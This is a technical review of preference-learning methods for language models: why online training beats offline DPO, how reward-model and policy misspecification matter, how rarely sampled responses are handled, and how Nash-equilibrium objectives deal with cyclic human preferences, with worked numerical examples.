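The experiments trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same 93,000 comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Online and offline training both used the DPO loss with the same settings. The policy generated its samples in a single batch, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline.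 Even so, when training started from the supervised model, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline method's, with GPT-4o as judge. The gap was about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons.

Further runs tested other explanations for the gap. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training cannot explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier.

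Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs that the supervised model had written and GPT-4o had labelled. A round of online training after offline DPO still raised the win rate, but online training that started from the supervised model now only matched offline DPO. The judging–writing account seems to predict a gain there too, so this result is some evidence against it. It fits better with the view that pairs are most useful when the policy itself wrote them.

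Other measurements support the claim that judging summaries is relatively simple. A reward model that scores a whole summary predicted held-out comparisons better than one that adds up token log-probabilities, even though both used the same backbone and data. The reward implied by a DPO policy did worst. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one as large as the policy.

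Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap should vanish when writing is no more complicated than judging. For two-word summaries, where the difference in complexity is small, online training added only about one point to the win rate. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To judge summaries this way, a model would need the person's summary, which it could then copy. Online training gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the model still had room to improve.

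### When a model cannot represent the right answer

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop the premise that both models can express the correct preferences. They assume unlimited data and exact training, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
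| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

A small example shows why RLHF can do better than DPO when the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy. Three responses start with equal probability. The first has a reward of 2.08 and the others have 0, so with β = 1 the optimal policy would give them 80%, 10% and 10%. The network, however, can produce only 80/19/1 or 50/25/25. RLHF with an accurate reward model selects 80/19/1, which scores 1.11 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.98 for 50/25/25. DPO selects 50/25/25, because its average loss over the three possible pairs is 0.55, compared with 0.80 for 80/19/1. The 80/19/1 distribution gives very different probabilities to the two zero-reward responses, which are equally good. DPO penalises that error heavily, even though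 the policy should seldom write either response.

DPO should do better in the opposite case, when the policy is capable but the reward model is too limited to capture information in the comparisons that the policy could have learned from directly. This could happen when a developer pairs a large policy with a small or poorly trained reward model.

In theory, online DPO cannot always close the gap with RLHF when only the policy is limited. When the policy and reward model are equally limited, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. But this version of online DPO receives true preference labels for its new samples, so its advantage does not explain why fresh samples might help when no human data is added.

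Shi and colleagues checked the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model. RLHF did better than DPO when they restricted only the policy, and worse when they restricted only the reward model. The DPO runs were online, so the experiment tested the effect of limiting each model, not the effect of using fresh data instead of fixed data.

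The same paper gives a mathematical version of the gap between judging and writing when data is limited. Its example is a task with two-token answers, a reward that depends on k of d features, and n comparisons to learn from. The reward model's error can fall as k · log d / n, while DPO's can fall no faster than d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

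The reward model achieves that rate only when it is fitted by searching for the best small subset of features, which is computationally hard. For a practical method that penalises large weights, the proven rate is √(k · log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least on the order of d², and in that range the practical method's guarantee is no better than d/n. The proof therefore establishes a gap only for the computationally hard method. However, in a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO when data was scarce.

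### The perceptual account

Liu and colleagues matched online training with fixed data by resetting the reference and clipping token ratios. Their explanation gives up the premise that both methods pursue the objective by which people judge the results. It draws on prospect theory, a description of how people make risky choices. In experiments with money, people act as if rare, extreme outcomes were more likely than they are. One standard formula for the perceived probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, when the true probability is a, is

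Ω(a) = a^γ / ( a^γ + (1 − a)^γ )^(1/γ)

At γ = 0.6, people treat a 1% chance as about 6% and a 90% chance as about 70%.

Liu and colleagues apply this to text by treating log(π/π_ref) as the outcome of a response. To maximise the value people perceive, training should weight responses by how likely people feel they are. Samples from the current policy roughly follow those perceived probabilities, while responses from a much better or worse model can be far from them. Liu and colleagues also prove that clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a sampling rule that imitates how people distort probabilities. On this view, online sampling is one way to get the right weighting, but a developer can also get it from fixed data.

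No experiment has measured how people perceive the probabilities of a language model's responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the pattern found in decisions about money applies. Resetting and clipping also helped in mathematics, where a program decides which answers are correct. A simpler explanation is that they keep each update small and close to the current policy.

The success with fixed data is also weak evidence about the value of a reward model. The same reward model, ArmoRM, labelled both the fixed and the fresh pairs, so the offline runs already had any benefit of training a reward model before the policy.

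### Regret bounds for greedy updates

Much of the theory of online preference learning assumes that every new pair receives a genuine preference label, which adds new information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) mainly argues that the first batch of labels moves the policy towards better responses, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons. An offline learner cannot improve its data this way, and its error falls only as √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data covers the optimal policy.

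Other results concern regret, the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always making the best choice. A greedy learner samples from the policy that is optimal for its current estimate, with no bonus for trying something new. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, because of the KL penalty, this learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

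That kind of regret measures how well the learner recovers the whole optimal distribution. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) considers only whether the highest-scoring response is the right one. Kang assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the best response leads the second best by some minimum margin. The chance of choosing wrongly after t comparisons then falls exponentially, as e^(−ct). Summing this over all rounds gives 1/(1 − e^(−c)), which is about 20 for c = 0.05, so total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs.

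This does not explain why online training performs better, because Kang proves the same exponential improvement for offline learning. His online bound is also looser than his offline one. If rewards lie between −B and B, the number of rounds in the online bound includes a factor of exp(8B/β), about 10³⁵ for B = 1 and β = 0.1, which the offline bound lacks. These bounds are upper limits, and in a simulation with six possible responses the online learner did far better than its bound, with regret per round close to zero well before round 100.

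### Where the explanations disagree

The test with two-word summaries fits both coverage and the judging–writing gap, because a dataset can cover short responses more easily. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because RLHF's advantage disappeared even though the length of the summaries was unchanged, and coverage gives no reason to expect that. However, a limited reward model would also remove the advantage. The reward model had no access to the human summaries that determined the score, and Shi and colleagues' theory predicts that RLHF loses its advantage when the reward model is inadequate.

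An advantage in judging cannot explain HyPO's gains, however, because its fresh samples had no labels from a reward model. Yet Swamy and colleagues found a large gap between the two methods even when both used the same DPO loss, with the KL penalty computed only on the pairs in the training data. Together, these results suggest at least two mechanisms: fresh samples keep the policy from drifting, and a reward model extracts something from the comparisons that DPO misses.

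Tang and colleagues found that shuffling an online run's pairs made them less useful. Neither mechanism predicts this, since the responses and labels stay the same. The result fits better with explanations that depend on how likely the current policy is to write each response, including Liu and colleagues'.

Two predictions remain largely untested. With enough human comparisons, the gap between judging and writing should stop mattering, but the summarisation dataset was too small to show any narrowing. The misspecification theory predicts that the better-performing method will change as developers vary the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately, but the direct test used only GPT-2 Large. Most of these experiments involve short summaries and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the relative importance of each mechanism in today's largest models is unknown.

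### Responses the model rarely writes

Fresh samples come from the policy, so they seldom include responses to which it assigns a low probability. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, 200,000 samples have an 18% chance of including it. Until it appears, no judge can prefer it, and training does not directly make it more probable.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make online DPO extremely slow. Their example has just two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. For β below about 0.087, there is a substantial chance that every policy stays clearly worse than the optimum for at least

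T = ½ · exp( 1/(8β) )

rounds, with one pair per round. This is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. A small β is exactly the setting in which the optimal policy would move far from the reference and write the rare response almost every time.

Offline and iterated DPO fail in the same example, so this problem is separate from the gap between fixed and fresh data. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for training that seeks a Nash policy.

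Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one, y_ref, from the reference policy. Training then minimises

α · Σ log π(y_ref|x) + L_DPO

with both terms summed over all pairs so far. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already writes, which leaves more for unusual ones. If a new response turns out to be bad, the judge's label corrects the policy, and if it is good, the policy has found something that ordinary sampling would probably have missed.

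Up to constants and logarithmic factors, XPO's error after T rounds is at most √( C_cov · log|Π| / T ), where |Π| is again the number of possible policies. The constant C_cov depends on the best sampling distribution, not on the reference policy. In the two-response example, sampling each response half the time gives each one at least half the probability it has under any policy, so C_cov is at most 2, however rare the better response is under the reference policy. The bound no longer grows exponentially in 1/β, although it still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer preference labels.

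The guarantee assumes that the labels for new responses reflect true preferences. When those labels come from a reward model fitted only to old comparisons, deliberate exploration is much riskier, because it favors unfamiliar responses, which the model scores least reliably.

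## Preferences that no score can represent, and the Nash equilibrium

The Bradley–Terry model behind RLHF and DPO gives each response a score, but some sets of preferences do not fit any set of scores. There is then no highest-scoring response to train towards. Nash-style methods, which were designed for this case, instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### A cycle among three answers

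Suppose a student asks why ice floats, and a model can give a one-sentence answer (A), an everyday comparison (B) or an explanation based on molecular structure (C). Three readers rank the answers differently:

- Ana prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Chloe prefers C to A and A to B.

Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that matched these majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. This is the Condorcet paradox. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar example to show that a population's preferences can be intransitive (they form a cycle) even when no individual's are.

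Changing the Bradley–Terry formula would not let scores represent cyclic preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can put the majority's choice first in every pair exactly when the preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle includes three answers that themselves form a cycle, so checking triples is enough.

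A reward model trained on cyclic preferences still assigns each answer a score. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If A, B and C are equally common, each averages 50%, so all three get the same score and the model predicts a tie for pairs where readers prefer one answer two to one. If A makes up half the samples and B and C a quarter each, the averages are 50%, 46% and 54%, and C scores highest. A policy trained on those scores would produce C more often. A reward model refitted to its samples would then score B highest, and the next would score A highest, so refitting every round could keep the policy cycling among the three answers.

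A preference model takes both answers as input, so it can learn the three percentages. With unlimited data, it would learn the same percentages however often each answer appeared, but when data is limited, it will be less accurate on answers it has rarely seen.

Reward models can also score the wrong answer highest when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But everyone prefers X to Y, so when all three answers are equally common, X has an average win rate of 63%, against 57% for Z, and the reward model scores X highest. If Y made up less than 20% of the samples, with X and Z still equally common, Z would score highest. Collecting new human comparisons on an improved policy's samples could correct this error, because the policy would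 rarely write Y.

### The preference game

With a preference model in place of a reward model, the natural measure of a policy is its win rate against another policy:

P(π ≻ π') = E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ], with y drawn from π and y' from π'

This defines a game in which one player chooses π, the other chooses π', and each receives its own win rate. The two payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The game is also symmetric, since both players choose from the same policies and swapping them swaps their payoffs. A Nash policy is one with the best worst case:

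π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

We write v for the win rate that π* guarantees, which is the highest any policy can guarantee. By symmetry, the same is true of the second player, so the lowest win rate to which it can hold the first is 1 − v. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, when players may randomise, the highest win rate one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold it. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. Since π* holds any opponent to at most one half, neither player can gain by switching when both use it, so both playing π* is a Nash equilibrium.

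In the ice example, the Nash policy gives each answer a probability of one third. Against a policy that always writes A, its win rate is 50% when it writes A, one third when it writes B and two thirds when it writes C, which averages 50%. Any other mixture loses more often than it wins against some policy. For example, a policy that writes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% of the time each loses to one that always writes C, which wins 51.7% of comparisons.

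The guarantee covers the worst case, so a Nash policy may not have the highest win rate against a particular opponent, such as the fixed one in a benchmark like AlpacaEval. For example, a policy that always writes C wins 67% of the time against an opponent that always writes A.

Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player, with strength τ, and prove that the penalised game has exactly one Nash policy. The penalty weakens the guarantee to

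P(π* ≻ π') ≥ ½ − τ · [ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ]

At τ = 0.01, a rival that has moved 10 nats further from the reference policy could win up to 60% of comparisons.

Winning comparisons and maximising the average score can be different aims even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In another of their examples, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a constraint makes the policy write the first twice as often as the second. Mixing only those two gives an average score of 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 from always writing the third, but the third answer wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mixture. This happens because a very high score can raise the average a lot, but can't raise the chance of winning a comparison above 100%. A KL penalty restricts the policy in a similar way, so the two aims can also favour different policies in ordinary training.

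### From voting theory to language models

The idea comes from the study of voting. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". An election may have no candidate who beats all the others, but some lottery over the candidates always does at least as well as any rival.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought it into machine learning. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins. For example, a search engine might mix two rankings of results and see which one users click on. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one. Dudík and colleagues doubted that large sets of policies would usually contain one, and proposed the "von Neumann winner", a randomised policy that beats or ties every policy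 in the set. A von Neumann winner always exists, and it is the same as the Condorcet winner when there is one.

Two older alternatives to the Nash policy are the Copeland winner, which is the option that wins the most pairwise contests, and the Borda winner, which is the option with the highest average win rate. Duplicating an option can change either winner. Adding a copy of A to the ice example raises C's average win rate to 54%, while the Nash policy still gives A and its copy a combined probability of one third. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this robustness is useful.

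Munos and colleagues then made the equilibrium a training goal for preference learning, as did Swamy, Dann and colleagues in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text. Swamy and colleagues worked mainly on simulated control tasks and called the goal the Minimax Winner. They proved that one policy can play both sides of the game, so self-play can reach the equilibrium. They also liken reward-based training to choosing a Copeland winner, but the Borda winner is a closer match because of the result about average win rates.

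### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects a divided population better than a reward model does. Their example has three answers and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference within one pair of answers and is indifferent within the other two pairs.

| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
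| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

Indifferent people choose at random, so y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 − ε/2, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3 + ε/4. These preferences form a cycle. The response with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward, and that response is y₁ when ε is slightly positive and y₂ when ε is slightly negative. A policy that simply maximises reward would therefore switch from always writing y₁ to always writing y₂ if type 1 grew from 32.3% to 34.3% of the population.

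The Nash policy gives y₁ and y₂ each a probability of 1/3 + ε/2, and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε. The same change in the population would move y₁ and y₂ from 33.8% to 32.8% each, and y₃ from 32.3% to 34.3%.

The sudden switch happens only without a KL penalty. At ε = 0.01, the best-fitting scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by only about 0.02. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equal probability, RLHF would give y₁ a probability of about 37%, y₂ about 30% and y₃ about 33%. The problem appears as the effective penalty shrinks, for example when training runs for many rounds and the reference is reset in each one.

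The Nash policy responds smoothly to changes in the population, which is an advantage, but it does not represent groups in proportion to their size. When ε = 0.3, types 2 and 3 each make up 48.3% of people and type 1 makes up only 3.3%. The policy then gives y₃, the answer that type 3 favours, a probability of 3.3%, and gives y₂, which only type 1 favours, 48.3%. This happens because, in a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. With so few people of type 1, y₁ and y₂ are nearly tied, so y₃ gets very little.

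### How often judges form cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured cycles directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took three models at a time and had a language model judge each pair of answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, twice in each order. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge's preferences were intransitive.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
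|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance by this measure. Many of these cycles probably reflect a weak judge rather than a real conflict of values. Xu and colleagues found that position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular position, was a significant cause but not the only one. Rewording the instructions does not seem to solve the problem, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports only limited improvement from trying six prompt templates.

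Both judges date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the stronger judge's preferences formed the most cycles when the models were similar in quality, and in self-play all the answers come from one model. Cycles could therefore be more common in a training loop than in these results.

Cycles could also occur between whole models, even with a judge that ranks every response perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three policies that choose at random from the numbers {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, where the higher number wins. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. But when Xu and colleagues compared 20 real models, they found no cycles in the overall win rates. They did find a few when they judged each pair only once, with the answers in random order.

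None of these studies measured cycles among people comparing chatbot answers. Liu and colleagues instead used a simulation to estimate how likely a cycle is. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and a population is a mixture of people holding these rankings. About 6% of all possible mixtures gave a cycle. This estimate assumes that every mixture is equally likely, which may not be true of real populations.

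They prove that with at least three labelers, the probability of no cycle among n answers falls exponentially with n, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This holds whether the labelers rank the answers at random or follow the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and people tend to rank heavier answers higher. But a single cyclic triple counts as a cycle, and 100 answers contain 161,700 triples. The cycle might involve only answers that nobody would want the model to give.

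Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. If the weights differ, polling enough people about a fixed set of answers would therefore remove every cycle. The cycles in the theorem depend on who happens to be on a small panel, so they are not evidence that a large population's preferences are cyclic.

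### When one answer beats all the others

If some answer beats every other one, the Nash policy always gives that answer, even when the others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy is a single answer only when such a winner exists. In one of their examples, 53%, 52% and 51% of the population prefer the winner to each of three other answers, which form a cycle. The Nash policy never gives any of those three, although nearly half the population prefers each of them to the winner.

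When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the highest-scoring answer beats all the others, so unpenalised RLHF and the Nash policy both produce only that answer. The Nash policy gives more varied answers only when no single answer beats all the others.

Liu and colleagues argue that usually no answer beats all the others. Under their assumptions, the chance that one of n answers does so tends to zero as n grows, roughly as 1/√n for three labelers and faster for larger panels. They conclude that the Nash policy is more likely to preserve minority preferences. But this conclusion also depends on small panels. In a large population that follows the Luce model, the answer with the greatest weight beats every other, so the Nash policy always gives that answer.

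A KL penalty reduces the collapse. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and the reference policy gives each 50%. The penalised Nash policy gives the first answer 52.5% at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 0.01 and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.001. How well a trained model represents the minority may therefore depend more on the penalty than on whether it was trained on a game or a reward.

### What the preference model has to get right

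The payoffs in practice come from a learned preference model, which will contain errors. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study which errors matter by replacing the true preference P with Ψ(P), where Ψ can be any function. They prove that the game still selects an answer that beats all others, whenever one exists, if and only if

Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t > ½

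A preference model can therefore misjudge the size of every majority, provided that it gets the side right and treats identical answers as tied.

When no single answer wins, the natural generalisation is the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. A method is Smith-consistent if it only ever gives answers from this set. The undistorted game has this property. For functions that are continuous at ½, Shi and colleagues prove that a distorted game has it if and only if Ψ also satisfies

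Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½)

For a learned model, this means that the probability that y beats y' and the probability that y' beats y must add up to one. They point out that several preference models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this.

If a model's two win probabilities for a pair don't sum to 100%, even a small error can greatly change the resulting policy. Suppose three good answers form a cycle, three weaker answers form another, and every good answer beats every weaker one by 51% to 49%. Within each cycle, the winner of a pair is preferred 90% of the time. The learned model gets the 51% and 49% right but gives the winners within a cycle 95% and the losers 20%, which adds up to 115%. It still picks the right winner in every pair, but the policy with the best worst case now gives the weaker answers 40% of the probability, because answers score higher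 on average against their own group than against the other. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging, as Guo and colleagues did in OAIF, makes the two probabilities sum to 100% again.

A stricter idea of diversity is preference matching, in which the policy's probabilities mirror opinion. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the policy should give them 51% and 49%. For preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the target is

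π(y|x) = exp( r(x,y) ) / Σ exp( r(x,y') )

Shi and colleagues prove that if a game's payoffs are a smooth function of pairwise preferences, there are always some target policies that are not its only solution. The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities and is fixed when the answers are identical. A suitable game exists if its payoffs may also depend on the total number of possible answers, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

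The theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty or reward-based methods. RLHF's optimal policy equals this target when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Real reference policies are far from uniform, but Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that reaches the target by modifying the RLHF objective.

### Showing the user several answers

An application might generate k answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how well a policy can do in this setting. The policy wins if the user likes at least one of its k answers as much as a rival policy's single answer.

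Showing a user more samples from a Nash policy may barely help. If 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the policy always writes A, so the other 49% never see the answer they want, even in ten samples. Cai and Zheng prove that, for any small margin, there are preferences under which the Nash policy's guaranteed win rate stays within that margin of one half, however many samples the user sees.

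Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players, in which a player wins if the user prefers its answer to all k of the others. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same policy, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching policies, so any rival beats k samples from that policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The k samples therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine. Cai and Zheng also prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

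For the 51–49 split with k = 2, the equilibrium policy writes A about 50.5% of the time. About a quarter of users would then find their preferred answer in neither sample, compared with 49% under the Nash policy. If the user sees only one answer, however, a policy designed for k samples has a guaranteed win rate of only 1/(k + 1), or one third for k = 2. The best policy thus depends on how many answers an application will show, which a developer would have to decide before training.

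### Is a majority winner the right aim?

The main argument for the Nash policy is that a majority would never prefer another policy to it. This is a reasonable minimum standard when people disagree, but it depends only on how many people prefer an answer, not on how much they care. If 51% slightly prefer a joke and 49% find it deeply hurtful, the unpenalised Nash policy tells the joke. Standard preference labels do not record how strongly people feel, so a reward model trained on them could not reliably account for this either.

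The five-labeler example that Liu and colleagues use to criticise RLHF can also support the opposite conclusion. Z is the majority's favourite, but two of the five people rank it last. X, which the reward model scores highest, is everyone's first or second choice. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether a majority winner or a broadly acceptable compromise is better, and anyone who chooses a training objective is also choosing between the two.

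Randomising also has limited benefits. If a model always gave answer A in the ice example, Ana would always get her first choice, Chloe her second and Ben his last. The Nash policy gives each person each answer a third of the time. Swamy and colleagues value this because no large group is consistently unhappy. This is fairer over many questions, but the average rank of the answers people receive is the same. Randomising can be harmful for factual questions, where people may disagree only because some of them are wrong.

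The choice of objective matters more when training is repeated. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that no process that repeatedly curates a model's outputs using Bradley–Terry preferences can simultaneously preserve diversity, ensure symmetric influence and avoid depending on its starting point. The theorem concerns score-based selection, so it does not rule out Nash training. But an unpenalised Nash policy also loses diversity whenever one answer beats all the others.

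When a cycle comes from pooling people with different tastes, another remedy is to condition the reward model on the user. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a consistent ranking, so such a model could represent all three. A policy trained with it could give Ana the one-sentence answer, Ben the comparison and Chloe the molecular explanation, which no single mixture of answers can do. However, this requires information about the user that a prompt often lacks.

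## Training rules that aim at the equilibrium

Although a Nash policy exists, finding it directly from its definition would require win rates between all possible responses, and a language model can write far too many to list. Nash-style methods instead start from the current policy and repeatedly improve it against itself, using an update from the study of repeated games.

### Win rate as the reward

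The update first scores each response by its probability of beating a response from the current policy:

w_t(y) = E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ], with y' drawn from π_t

It then multiplies the response's probability by the exponential of that score:

π_(t+1)(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( η · w_t(y) ) / Z_t(x)

The step size η controls how far the policy moves in one round, and Z_t(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire studied this rule in the 1990s under the name Hedge. It is also the solution to the RLHF objective with reward w_t, reference policy π_t and β = 1/η, so many of the techniques used in RLHF and DPO also apply here.

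An answer's win rate changes with the policy, unlike its score from a fixed reward model. In the example of the student who asks why ice floats, when the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, their win rates are 50%, 46% and 54%. One update with η = 10 moves the policy to 48% A, 16% B and 36% C. C is now more common and B usually beats C, so B's win rate rises to 48%, while A's falls to 47%.

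Rosset and colleagues show that an exact round always produces a policy that does at least as well as its predecessor in direct comparisons:

P(π_(t+1) ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + (1/η) · KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

In the ice example, this guarantees the new policy a win rate of at least 50.4%, and the actual figure is 50.9%. But a policy can beat the previous one without getting closer to the equilibrium. When preferences form a cycle, a series of policies can keep cycling even though each one beats the one before it.

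An exact round is infeasible for a language model because w_t(y) is an average over everything the current policy might write and Z_t(x) is a sum over all possible responses. The methods differ largely in how they estimate or avoid these two quantities.

### Why one policy can play both sides

The traditional way to solve such a game is to train two learners against each other. If each has low regret, meaning that it does almost as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. For language models, this would require keeping two large models in memory, and training neural networks against each other is often unstable.

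Swamy and colleagues prove that a preference game needs only one learner. Each player scores a response by its chance of beating the other player's policy. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, they compute the same scores and make the same update in every round. The second player is therefore always a copy of the first and can be left out. After T rounds, the average of all the learner's policies is within 2 · Reg(T)/T of the equilibrium, where Reg(T) is the total regret.

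The argument again requires a judge whose two win probabilities for a pair add up to one.

Self-play preference optimization (SPO), introduced by Swamy and colleagues, samples several responses, compares every pair, and sets each response's reward to the share of comparisons it won. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises that reward. Rosset and colleagues argue that SPO is hard to scale to language models because the policy, the reward and the baseline used to reduce noise all have to change together.

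### Nash-MD and the mixed opponent

SPO aims at the game without a KL penalty. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced, aims at the penalised game, whose penalty has strength τ. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ητ)

The new policy then starts from this mixture and plays against it:

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_mix(y|x) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_mix | x) )

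A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities. If the current policy gives one of two responses 90% and the reference gives it 50%, a mixture with a weight of 0.25 on the reference gives it 84%.

The update applies the penalty by starting from the mixture, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. Online mirror descent, the standard algorithm for such games, also starts from the mixture but scores responses against π_t. Munos and colleagues used the mixture as the opponent too, which let them prove last-iterate convergence for an algorithm that doesn't store earlier policies.

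For a neural network, they replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The current policy writes y, the mixture writes y', and training changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y' | x) − ½ − τ · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Suppose the preference model gives y an 80% chance of winning, and the policy's log-probability for y is 10 nats above the reference's. At τ = 0.01, the result is (0.8 − 0.5) − (0.01 × 10) = 0.2, so training makes y more probable. Subtracting one half reduces noise without changing the average gradient, and it removes the need for a value function.

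Sampling from the mixture is itself an approximation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which mixes the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time. Suppose both models start an answer with "Ice" or "Water" equally often and agree on what follows "Ice". After "Water", the current policy gives two possible continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference reverses them. With equal weights, mixing token by token starts with "Ice" 50% of the time, whereas mixing over whole answers would do so 62.5% of the time, because it favours answers that both models consider likely.

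Munos and colleagues tested different mixtures on summarising Reddit posts, in experiments first published in 2023. PaLM 2 Large compared the resulting models:

| Weight on the reference | Win rate against self-play | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% |
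| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference only) | 21.1% | 14.8% |

Weights from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, but 0.25 barely beat self-play while the weights on either side did clearly better, so some of the variation is probably noise. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they caution that the comparison with RLHF also depends on the quality of two different judges. The poor results at high weights are clearer. The model trained only against the reference policy beat that policy 94.3% of the time, while the self-play model beat it 98.3% of the time. Once a model nearly always beats a fixed opponent, it probably learns little from further comparisons.

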